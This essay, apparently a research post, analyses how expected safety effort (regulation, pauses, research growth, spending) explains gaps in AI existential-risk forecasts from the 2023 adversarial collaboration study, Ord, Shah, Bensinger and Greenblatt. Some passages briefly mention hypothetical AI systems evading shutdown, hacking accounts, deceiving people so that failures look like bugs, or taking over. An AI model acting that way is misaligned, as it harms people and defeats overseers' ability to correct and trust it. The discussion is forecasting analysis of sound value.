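| Required testing | The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| "Muehlhauser policies" | At least 4 of 12 proposed US policies are being implemented | 65% | 15% |
| AI regulation | The US federal government has formally implemented at least 5 of the same 12 | 36% | 50% |
| Intergovernmental body | An organization with a budget of at least $20 million and both the US and China as members promotes AI safety standards and checks compliance, and leaders of alignment organizations think it understands existential risk | 25% | 15% |
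| Six-month pause | Enforced international agreements stop research on AI capabilities for at least six months | 5% | 3% |
| Alignment solution | There is a theoretical, in-principle solution that most people who have thought about it carefully agree should work | 5% | 5% |

The twelve policies come from a list that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023, while the study was under way.

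For the most part, the skeptics' answers don't suggest that they were relaxed because they expected governments to step in. They gave mandatory testing a 10% chance, while the concerned group gave it 80%, and they also thought the intergovernmental body and the pause were less likely. But they didn't think action was unnecessary. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response, because both were far too high.

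AI regulation is the exception, and the skeptics' answers about it are hard to reconcile with their answers about the Muehlhauser policies. Their median forecast was 50% for at least five policies being implemented but 15% for at least four. That is impossible if the same people answered both questions consistently, because implementing at least five policies means implementing at least four. The deadlines may differ by a year, since one is "by 2030" and the other "by December 31, 2030", but a year is probably too short to explain such a large difference. Some skeptics may have changed their minds as AI policy filled the news, or their first forecasts may have been careless.

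Participants spent about an hour on the AI regulation question, where the skeptics expected more action than the concerned group. They spent only ten minutes on each of the other questions in the table, including every one where the skeptics expected less action. The study doesn't settle which group expected more regulation, but it gives little support to the idea that the skeptics expected *much* more.

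### Swapping the groups' expectations

The concerned group put the risk at 18% if the US implemented at least five of the policies and at 27.8% if it didn't. Combining these with their own 36% chance of regulation gives

0.36 × 18% + 0.64 × 27.8% = 24.3%

and using the skeptics' 50% instead gives

0.50 × 18% + 0.50 × 27.8% = 22.9%

Giving the concerned group the skeptics' probability of regulation closes about 6% of the percentage-point gap between the groups' risk estimates and about 1% of the log gap. The skeptics put the risk at 0.10% with regulation and 0.14% without, so giving them the concerned group's 36% probability of regulation raises their estimate from 0.120% to 0.126%. This closes about 1% of the log gap and almost none of the percentage-point gap.

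The same calculation works for the other forms of safety effort.

| Measure | Concerned risk if it happens | If it doesn't | Estimate with own expectation | Estimate with skeptics' expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required testing | 21% | 21% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| "Muehlhauser policies" | 20% | 22.9% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| AI regulation | 18% | 27.8% | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| Intergovernmental body | 17% | 22.2% | 20.9% | 21.4% |
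| Six-month pause | 9% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

*The last two columns are own calculations.*

If the concerned group shared the skeptics' expectations about the Muehlhauser policies, the intergovernmental body or the pause, it would be *more* worried, and the gap between the groups would widen. The two groups' expectations differ most on testing, but adopting the skeptics' view there would not change the concerned group's estimate, because its median participant saw the same risk with or without mandatory tests. The question would count any testing requirement, however weak, which may be why neither group cared much about the answer.

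These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people. The overall estimate in the fourth column should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 20.9% to 24.3%, a spread larger than the effect of any swap. The individual forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute provides in anonymized form in its *adversarial collab* repository, could be used to calculate better figures. Each group has eleven people, so there are 121 pairs to test with one person from each group.

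Even if the conditional estimates are badly wrong, the AI regulation swap could explain at most about a sixth of the gap. The groups' expectations differ by 14 percentage points, so if regulation removed the entire 27.8% risk, the swap would account for 0.14 × 27.8% = 3.9 points (own calculation).

Rosenberg and colleagues' own measure gives a similar result. One of their best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would reduce the middle pair's disagreement by only about 5% on average. The two would be about 30 points apart if evaluators found these abilities and about 19 apart if they didn't, because the concerned forecaster would react much more strongly either way. The average gap shrinks because both thought evaluators were more likely not to find these abilities.

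The policy questions were less useful for reducing the disagreement. For the middle pair on each question, learning whether the US had adopted at least five of the policies would close 0.05% of the disagreement, while learning about the Muehlhauser policies would increase it by about 7%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that events before 2030 may come too early to reveal much about the rest of the century.

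### If both groups knew the measure would happen

The substitution test changes only how likely a measure is. Another test is to suppose both groups know the measure will happen and see how much they still disagree. The shares below compare each result with the study's initial medians of 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned risk | Skeptics' risk | Percentage-point gap closed | Log gap closed |
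|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 18% | 0.10% | 28% | 6% |
| Intergovernmental body | 17% | 0.10% | 32% | 7% |
| Six-month pause | 9% | 0.09% | 64% | 17% |
| Alignment solution | 2% | 0.10% | 92% | 46% |

*The last two columns are own calculations.*

An alignment solution would remove nearly all of the percentage-point gap. But forecasters answering this question assume that researchers have found a solution and that most people who have thought carefully about it agree it should work, however much effort it took. Their answers therefore don't show how much research effort they expect. The concerned group might expect an enormous effort and still give it a 5% chance of producing such a solution by 2030.

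Both groups gave the solution the same 5% chance, so swapping their expectations would change neither group's risk estimate. They disagree about how much a solution would reduce the risk. The concerned group's estimate would fall from 23.8% without a solution to 2% with one, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%.

The skeptics may have been indifferent because they think AI will be safe enough without a theoretical solution. One argued that AI experts underestimate "very good but not perfect guardrails". Or they may not trust the verdict, since the question left it to experts chosen by the concerned group. The skeptics were similarly unmoved by the possibility that several respected alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. One explained that because those researchers think so differently and had not convinced him or her so far, a change in their views might not mean much.

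Even with the theoretical solution, the concerned group's risk estimate would be 20 times the skeptics', so more than half of the gap between them on a log scale would remain. Some of the remaining gap could also reflect different expectations about effort, because such a solution only helps if developers use it.

### Policies as news about the world

The way the questions were posed could explain the low value of policy in these calculations. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants gave the risk they would expect after *learning* that an event had happened, not the risk if someone *made* it happen. They therefore draw few conclusions about whether participants thought a given event would be good or bad in itself.

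The clearest example is a question about developers trying to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it did something like hacking or taking control of a bank account. The system had to have cost at least $10 million. The concerned group put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if this happened and 17.8% if it didn't. The skeptics put it at 0.20% and 0.12%. Switching off such a system is a safety measure and seems unlikely to raise the risk, so participants were presumably reacting to the existence of a system that needed switching off.

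The same thing may have happened with regulation. If participants imagined Congress acting only after a scare, the concerned group's 27.8% and 18% understate how much regulation helps. But if the US regulates AI by 2030, it may also have a more competent government, which would exaggerate the benefit. Even so, all eleven concerned participants would have been less worried if they learned that the Muehlhauser policies were in place.

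There is also some evidence that participants were poor at predicting their own reactions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants often didn't expect particular policies to change their estimates much, but that a few then changed them substantially because AI policy got more attention in those two months. The median concerned participant would have lowered their risk estimate by about three points in response to four actual policies. Another concerned participant lowered theirs by 30 points, partly because the public and leading figures had started to talk about the problem.

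This is a good reason to distrust the small effects in the swap table, but a weaker reason to think the true effects are large enough to explain the disagreement. If the concerned group halved its 25%, as that participant halved a higher estimate, its gap with the skeptics would shrink by only about an eighth on a log scale (own calculation).

### The response skeptics expected once danger appeared

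Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless list society's response as one of four key disagreements. The others are how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult.

The skeptics' written comments support this. At the end of the study, several of them said that humans would react to a growing threat, shut down AI systems that behaved badly, or make AI safe through testing and restrictions. One called this the main disagreement between the groups, writing that "humans have a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned participants seemed to think. None of the concerned participants named policy as their main disagreement with the skeptics, but they did bring up safety effort in their arguments. One called the leading AI companies reckless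 for neglecting straightforward safety measures, and added that even those measures wouldn't be enough.

These comments are compatible with the skeptics' low forecasts for 2030. A skeptic can expect a strong response to danger but little growth in safety effort by 2030, because they expect no danger before then. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find the three dangerous abilities by 2030, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. If nothing alarming is likely to happen before 2030, a 10% chance of mandatory testing by that date is almost no evidence of what governments would do in an emergency.

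To measure what response forecasters expected, one would have to ask them how likely regulation is *if* evaluators find dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only about the risk of catastrophe given each event, so the evidence about the expected response is less direct.

One of the hour-long questions gives a little evidence about how forecasters expected society to respond. It asked about two escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, would be at least ten times as bad by the same measures. The second disaster would suggest that people had not responded well enough to the first. The median skeptic put the chance of both happening at 0.25% and said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.10% to 1.3%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, it would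 show that the skeptics were wrong about both how dangerous AI is and how well society responds.

The question about evaluators finding dangerous abilities helps separate those two errors, because such a finding would be evidence of danger without any failure to respond. The median skeptic put the risk at 1% in that case, and about 1.3 times as high after the two disasters. The ten-minute versions of the questions gave lower figures, 0.25% after the finding and 0.32% after the disasters, but the ratio was again about 1.3 (own calculations). This suggests that learning of one failed response would matter much less to the skeptics than learning that AI was dangerous. The comparison is loose, however, because a terrorist attack made possible by AI could count as one of the disasters, and the 1% probably already includes some hope that people would act on the evaluators' warning. One skeptic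 said that such a finding would lead people to step up their work on alignment and guardrails.

The concerned group's answers about the two disasters were inconsistent. After ten minutes of thought, their median estimate if the disasters happened was 37%, well above their usual estimate. After an hour, the median was 17%, below their usual estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The lower median could mean that many of them expected disasters to prompt the world to act, but the answers varied too widely for the median to show reliably what the group believed.

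Like the skeptics, some concerned participants expected society to respond helpfully to warnings of danger. One said that if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, an adequate policy response would become more likely, but advanced AI would also be closer than expected. The participant was unsure which would matter more.

The best figure for long-run restraint comes from a survey about outcomes by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, "because of coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs to deployment, or some other reason". Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The concerned group's median was 4%. The difference is large, and it is in the direction one would expect if skeptics trusted people to hold back.

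Suppose all of that 20.4% were due to caution. If the concerned group used it in place of their own 4% and kept the same risk in all other futures, their final estimate would fall from 20% to 16.6%. This would close 17% of the percentage-point gap with the skeptics' final estimate, or 4% of the gap on a log scale (own calculations). Caution probably accounts for less than the full 20.4%, since some powerful AI would stay undeployed only because it cost too much.

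People could also respond after a disaster. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. The concerned median was therefore 32 times the skeptical one, compared with about 167 times for existential catastrophe at the end of the study. On a log scale, roughly a third of the gap between the groups on existential catastrophe arises in the step from mass death to existential catastrophe (own calculation). Recovery could explain some of this third. Skeptics raised the possibility that AI would cause civilization to collapse, but that the survivors would rebuild and then either control AI or not develop it. Reasons unrelated to recovery could also contribute, such as people in remote places being hard to reach or an AI system having no reason to kill them.

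The remaining two-thirds of the log gap concern whether AI would kill most of humanity in the first place, and a good early response could lower that risk. But the skeptics were much less optimistic about the more distant future. Their median chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI before 2100 was 7.6%, compared with the concerned group's 35%. For the next thousand years, they put the chance at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. These outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and well-being scores below 4 out of 10.

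The skeptics' thousand-year figure is easier to explain if they were optimistic mainly because they expected the danger to take a long time to arrive. If their main reason were that society always deals with danger in time, the figure should be lower. One skeptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because it takes time to build such an AI system, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. That delay would also give safety researchers more time, but the skeptic didn't mention this as a reason.

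## Estimates that state the level of safety effort

Participants in the 2023 study estimated the risk if a single measure took effect, such as a testing law or a six-month pause. A few others have estimated the risk at an overall level of safety effort, or have at least said what level their estimate assumes. Dividing a forecaster's estimate at the lowest level of effort by their estimate at the highest roughly shows how much they think effort matters. For Nora and Viktor, who both put the risk at 20% with low effort and 2% with high effort, the ratio is ten.

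### Ord's two bullets

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His total for all existential risks, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, is 1 in 6. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he doesn't define "unaligned AI" precisely, so it is unclear which kinds of AI catastrophe the 1 in 10 covers.

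Ord is much clearer about safety effort. His estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". He expects people to respond to growing risks with substantial efforts, and says his numbers would otherwise have been substantially higher. He writes that people often assume "business as usual" instead, with concern and spending staying where they are today.

He illustrates the difference with Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he thinks it will remove one before pulling the trigger, and might just have time to remove the other if it really tries. With six chambers, the risk is about 1 in 3 under business as usual and half that, 1 in 6, with the response he expects.

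Ord gives a business-as-usual figure only for all existential risks together, not for AI alone. If AI risk doubled without a response, as the total does, it would rise from 10% to 20%. Even if AI accounted for the whole increase in the total, AI risk would rise only to about 27% (own calculations).

Ord's 1 in 10, like Carlsmith's 5%, already accounts for expected safety efforts, so someone who lowers it because governments are starting to pay attention is probably counting the same effort twice. Ord gives roughly even odds that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within the century, so even with the efforts he expects, his estimate implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if it does arrive (own calculation).

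### Shah's default

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave one of the best-known estimates of risk under reduced safety effort. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Asya Bergal asked him how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he objected that nobody can predict the future.

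The summary by AI Impacts states the claim more narrowly, as a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by optimizing against humans, even with no further intervention from current *longtermists*, people who give great weight to the far future. Shah later endorsed this wording as the best of several versions in circulation, and added that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. The estimate excludes misuse and other ways AI could ruin the future.

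Shah excludes the efforts of only one group of people and still expects a great deal from everyone else, so this is not an estimate of the risk with no safety effort at all. His main reason for optimism is that AI will probably improve gradually, so systems will fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction. He thinks researchers will then fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. He gives the example of fairness, which attracted a lot of research once people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly.

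He also expects developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Bergal suggested that competition might push people to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah thought this was somewhat untrue. He argued that even if the US and China both believed that whoever reached AGI first would win everything, extinction would still be worse than losing, so they would take significantly fewer risks.

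Shah's 10% risk therefore already assumes a strong response in safety effort. He said several people would disagree with this part of his argument, and that historical case studies of how AI researchers handle problems by default could change his mind. Bergal raised the harder objection that a system might deceive people, who would then mistake the failure for an ordinary bug. Shah thought it would be strange if nobody had caught a weaker system deceiving people earlier, but admitted he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen. Carlsmith is less confident about this because he thinks more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehavior people will catch.

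In a later online discussion, Shah put numbers on other levels of effort, which he described as very made up.

| What longtermists do | Shah's risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 in 10 |
| About what he expects | 1 in 20 |
| Surprisingly much | 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 |
| Whatever they do, it is very successful | 1 in 1,000 |

The ratio between the first row and the third is 2.5 to 3. When someone asked why extra effort would achieve so little, Shah said it was more because he expected effort to grow a lot anyway and solve the easier problems than because research was already hitting diminishing returns. Like Nora, he could give a low estimate and expect little benefit from *additional* work while believing that safety work as a whole is very effective.

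The ratio of 100 in the last row describes the effect of safety work succeeding, not the effect of more effort. A forecaster could believe that a complete solution would nearly eliminate the risk and also that doubling the number of researchers would hardly make that solution more likely. The concerned group's answers about an alignment solution in the 2023 study have the same limitation.

The speed of AI progress matters at least as much to Shah as the presence of longtermists. In the interview, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he endorsed this number even less than his others. In the later discussion, he said that such jumps should perhaps add five percentage points to his 1 in 10 estimate without longtermists and four to his overall estimate of 1 in 20, which would raise them to about 15% and 9%. Thinking more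 about sudden jumps therefore nearly doubled his overall estimate, while removing the longtermists had exactly doubled it (own calculations). The two factors overlap, since on his view a sudden jump is dangerous largely because it leaves no time for the correction he otherwise expects.

According to Shah, Ord liked the idea of asking, as Shah did, about risk without action from longtermists, but thought it clearer not to condition on anything, because it's usually unclear what the condition means. This worry is reasonable, because it is hard to imagine AI research in 2019 without longtermists but otherwise unchanged, and two people who try may imagine quite different worlds.

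### Ten thousand researchers for two hundred years

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at organizations including OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be far less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median for that question was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

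Bensinger explained "enough" by asking respondents to compare the expected future with that of an otherwise similar world with a huge technical safety effort. For instance, technology for running human minds on computers might let ten thousand top researchers work on the problem for what felt to them like two hundred years, well before AGI, without changing anything else.

The first question is therefore about how much risk an enormous research effort would remove. If one person had given both median answers, and every loss counted in the first question also counted in the second, the effort would cut that person's risk by a factor of three, from 30% to 10%. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives very different results for individual respondents.

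| Too little research | AI not doing what deployers intended | Risk left after the huge effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| 25% | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| 60% | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 26% | 66% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |

*The last two columns are own calculations.*

A respondent could give a low ratio in this table without thinking safety effort is futile. The person in the last row wrote that technical research was necessary, but that avoiding disaster would take a major effort on a much broader range of problems. The person in the row above worried that developers might apply a solution badly or ignore it, that safe systems might be less capable and lose out to unsafe ones, and that alignment might be impossible. The first two worries concern other kinds of safety effort, which Bensinger asked people to hold fixed.

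The subtraction makes no sense for some respondents. One answered 73% to the first question and 70% to the second, because technical research could also prevent AI disasters unrelated to misalignment.

Several respondents found it hard to vary only the amount of research. The person who answered 25% and 30% reasoned that a civilization willing to carry out such a project must also be willing to pause everything else and give up some competitive advantage, and that this willingness would remove most of the risk. Another thought that a world with tremendous technical effort would probably also put far more effort into governance and ethics. Bensinger had told them to suppose that nothing else changed, but both partly treated the research as evidence of the kind of world it was.

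Small details of the imagined effort also mattered. One respondent, who answered 15% and 30%, had pictured the ten thousand researchers giving a blueprint to whoever built AGI, who might not follow it. If the researchers built AGI themselves, the respondent's first answer would rise to about the same as the second, which implies that the researchers would remove nearly all the risk. The respondent's ratio could therefore be two or almost unlimited, depending on who builds AGI.

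The medians are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought. Bensinger approached people who already worked on the risk, and only 38% of them replied. Knowing that he considered the risk high may also have influenced their answers.

### Political will

Greenblatt's five estimates from 2025 (see the first section) range from a 7% risk of AI takeover with the most political will to 75% with the least. The ratio is about 11 (own calculation), larger than any ratio above that compares levels of effort. Greenblatt's scenarios also cover a wider range of human behavior than Shah's comparison, because they vary what governments and companies do as well as what one community contributes.

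Ranking scenarios by political will assumes that more of it means less danger, which isn't always obvious. *Plan A by AI 2040* reviews a scenario published in 2026 that shows how hard the ranking can be at the top of the scale. In the scenario's Plan A, countries agree to slow AI down, companies share their research, and AI progress nearly stops around 2035, when systems match top human experts at almost everything. People hand control to AI systems they trust in about 2040. The scenario describes Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length, as the most promising alternative.

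A forecaster could reasonably put the risk higher under Plan S than under Plan A, even though Plan S asks for more restraint and so might seem to be the higher level of effort. The reviewer thinks Plan S would increase the danger from secret projects, slow some of the most promising safety research, and probably be less stable politically because the economy would grow much more slowly.

Ambitious plans can also fail partway through. The review quotes Tom Davidson's argument that Plan A allows the world to accumulate a great deal of computing power, so if the agreement then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. The reviewer isn't convinced, because people would also have learned more about alignment by the time the race started. Anyone who gives a single probability for the highest level of effort has to average over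 such failures or state that the number applies only if the agreement holds.

### Epidemics and safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covers a narrower outcome, for which forecasters have more evidence. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

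The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts for 2028 and participants' estimates of how various safeguards would change the risk. A measure that affects only the AI models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, can at best remove the risk that the models add, lowering the total from 1.5% to 0.3%, a factor of five (own calculation). A measure that also hinders people who aren't using AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could in principle bring the risk below 0.3%.

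These are yearly risks, while most estimates of AI catastrophe cover many decades. If both risks stayed constant for 75 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 68% at the higher rate and 20% at the lower one, so the ratio would shrink from 5 to 3.4 (own calculations). Ratios shrink over long periods because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Two forecasters who agree on how much a safeguard reduces yearly risk can therefore report different ratios for the century.

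In 2025, a company called Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of the forecasters slightly lowered their predictions for 2028 after seeing the results, and that their forecasts moved much closer together once they had also seen one another's. They said they would expect the chance of an outbreak only to double if a future trial found that language models improved performance fivefold. The two groups in the 2023 study had no comparable experiment, which may partly explain why two months of discussion brought them so little closer.

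### The price of reducing risk

Economists usually ask how much a reduction in risk is worth, and treat effort as something to buy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP on it every year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

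In most of the cases Jones then models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. His subject includes both misaligned AI and, in slides from August 2025, people who use AI to do harm, for example by designing a very lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the case for spending depends on how much of it money can remove. A simple formula, which is *an illustration and not Jones's own*, shows how this works:

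risk = *u* + (*r* − *u*) / 2^*s*

Here *r* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *u* is the part of the risk that spending cannot remove, and *s* is yearly spending as a percentage of GDP. Each additional 1% of GDP halves the removable part. If *r* is 1% and *u* is 0.2%, spending 1% of GDP gives a risk of 0.2% + 0.8%/2 = 0.6%.

| Yearly spending | Risk | Value of the last 1% of GDP spent, per person |
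|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – |
| 1% of GDP | 0.6% | $40,000 |
| 2% of GDP | 0.4% | $20,000 |
| 3% of GDP | 0.3% | $10,000 |

Using Jones's round numbers, spending 5% of GDP for twenty years costs about $100,000 per person, so each 1% costs about $20,000. In this example, the first 1% is worth much more than it costs, the second is worth about what it costs, and the third is worth less. How much to spend depends on what each additional dollar achieves, which can't be read from a headline estimate.

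In this example, the risk never falls below 0.2% however much a country spends, so even unlimited safety effort cannot cut it by more than a factor of five. Safety effort could cut a risk by a factor of 250 only if at most 0.4% of the original risk were unavoidable (own calculation).

### How far a change in expected effort can move an estimate

The table lists the published estimates that give a usable ratio. Jones isn't included because his result is an amount of spending, and his headline calculation doesn't assume any particular reduction in risk.

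| Forecaster | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Ratio | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | About 33% if concern and spending stay the same | About 17% with the response he expects | 2 | Existential catastrophe from any cause, 100 years |
| Shah | 10% with nothing further from longtermists | 3.3–4% with surprisingly much | 2.5–3 | Extinction by AI that works against humans, no date |
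| Bensinger's respondents (medians) | 30% with the research they expect | About 10% with a huge research effort | 3 | Drastic loss of the future's value, no date |
| Biology experts (median) | 1.5% with capable models | 0.3% if safeguards remove everything AI adds | 5 at most | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 75% with the least political will | 7% with the most | 11 | AI takeover |

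*Ratios are own calculations, as are the 10% for Bensinger's respondents and both of Ord's percentages.*

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because an epidemic in one year and the loss of humanity's future are very different outcomes. The ratios are a little more comparable, but they also involve different levels of effort. Ord's lowest level is roughly the highest that Shah would have considered business as usual in 2019. The highest level in Bensinger's survey is a research project that nobody expects to happen.

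Still, each ratio limits how far its forecaster's headline estimate can move. The headline is an average of the conditional estimates, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If a forecaster's estimates for the lowest and highest effort differ by a factor of ten, changing only how much effort they expect can change their headline by at most a factor of ten.

The initial medians in the 2023 study were 25% for concerned forecasters and 0.10% for skeptics, a factor of 250 apart. If a concerned forecaster at 25% thinks safety effort can change the risk tenfold, changing their assumption about effort could lower the estimate to 2.5% at the lowest, which is still 25 times the skeptics' figure. Even that would require them to go from being certain that effort will be as low as possible to being certain that it will be as high as possible. The change would close 90% of the gap in percentage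 points but only 42% of the gap on a log scale (own calculations).

Forecasters are rarely that certain about the level of effort. If one gives the highest effort a 90% chance and another gives the lowest effort a 90% chance, with no levels in between, a tenfold difference in risk between the two levels makes their overall estimates differ by a factor of only 4.8 (own calculation). Anyone who accepts all five of Greenblatt's numbers must put the risk at 7% or more, far above 0.10%, because the risk is 7% even with the most political will.

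The limit can fail if the forecaster's estimate assumes that they have *learned* the level of effort, rather than that someone has *set* it. Rosa's two answers of the first kind, 4% and 3.6%, have a ratio of only 1.1, yet her headline estimate would almost triple, from 3.8% to 11%, if she stopped believing that people respond to danger. A small ratio is therefore a reliable limit only if the forecaster imagined a different level of effort with the danger unchanged. Bensinger asked his respondents to do that, with mixed success.

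The ratios might also be larger if forecasters considered a wider range of effort. Shah's lowest level includes everything that ordinary AI researchers would do to fix their systems. His 70% for a sudden jump in ability is a very rough stand-in for a world in which nobody has time to fix anything. It is about 21 times the 3.3% he gives for surprisingly high effort (own calculation), but some of that difference comes from the jump itself rather than the missing effort.

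## Whether safety effort has grown as forecasters expected

Carlsmith, Ord and Shah all counted on safety effort growing, and participants in the 2023 study put probabilities on particular laws and agreements. By December 2026, enough had happened to check some of these expectations. But none of the three said how fast they expected effort to grow, and most of the 2023 study's questions won't be resolved until 2030.

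### People, papers and money

The most detailed count of the AI safety field found the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. An updated count for 2025 found about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. At face value, the field grew to 2.75 times its size in three years, or by about 40% a year (own calculation).

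Some of that growth may come from better counting. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page that draws on the 2025 count, gives yearly growth of 21% for technical work and 30% for other work. At those rates, the field would have had about 570 people in 2022 and nearly doubled by 2025, rather than nearly tripled (own calculation). The count also covers only organizations that describe their work as AI safety. The page cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at the big AI companies and in universities.

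Research papers grew faster than the workforce. The table shows how many of the papers accepted at major machine-learning conferences were about safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |

Between 2021 and 2024, the number of safety papers rose twelvefold while the conferences roughly doubled in size, so safety's share of the papers rose about sixfold (own calculations). By 2026, the yearly number of safety papers was more than 100 times the 2019 number. The count relies on a classifier to identify safety papers, and some of the growth may come from researchers describing familiar work in newly fashionable terms. But the increase is probably too large for relabeling to explain all of it.

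Safety fares much worse in comparisons with investment. *Field Building Analysis*, from the same wiki, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The two sums are not directly comparable, because some of the capital spending has little to do with advanced AI and the philanthropic figure leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety.

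If the safety workforce had kept growing by 40% in 2026 while investment grew by 77%, investment per safety worker would have risen by about 26% (own calculation). Safety effort would then have grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to the industry. So one team's argument in the 2022 tournament that AI safety would keep growing could be right, and so could another argument that it was falling behind AI capabilities.

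The type of safety work determines whether total effort or effort relative to the rest of the industry matters more. Once somebody publishes a method for giving AI systems reliable objectives, every developer can use it, so the total amount of research matters even if the rest of the industry grows faster. Monitoring has to keep up with the number and capabilities of AI systems, so a monitoring team that grows by 40% a year can still fall behind if these grow faster.

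### Counting researchers when AI does some of the research

Headcounts have also become a worse measure of research effort, because AI systems now do part of the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the percentage is rough. The figure covers AI development generally, not safety research specifically, but safety researchers also write code and run experiments, and the same tools can help them.

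Suppose, for illustration, that ten safety researchers hand 26% of their work to AI and use the time they save to do more research. They would then produce as much as 13.5 researchers did before, even though their headcount had not grown.

AI systems that do research would also help capabilities researchers, so they might not help safety catch up. Safety could even benefit less, because developers can often tell whether a new technique makes a model faster or better at mathematics, but a flawed alignment technique may look as if it works. If the AI system doing the research is itself misaligned, its results need especially careful checking, at least some of it by people.

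A better count of research effort would therefore include both how much computing power safety teams have and how much time skilled people spend checking the results, since a company could double the computing power without any increase in checking.

### Where the 2023 policy questions stand

The 2023 questions are easier to compare with the record because Rosenberg and colleagues wrote down what would settle them.

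By December 2026, the US government still did not require testing of AI systems before deployment. In September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. State legislation, including Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, does not count as a US government requirement.

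Federal requirements can also disappear. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Executive orders, statutes and regulations all count for the question about at least five of Luke Muehlhauser's twelve proposed policies. If the evidence is ambiguous, a panel of experienced forecasters will decide, with the skeptics and the concerned group recommending equal numbers of panelists.

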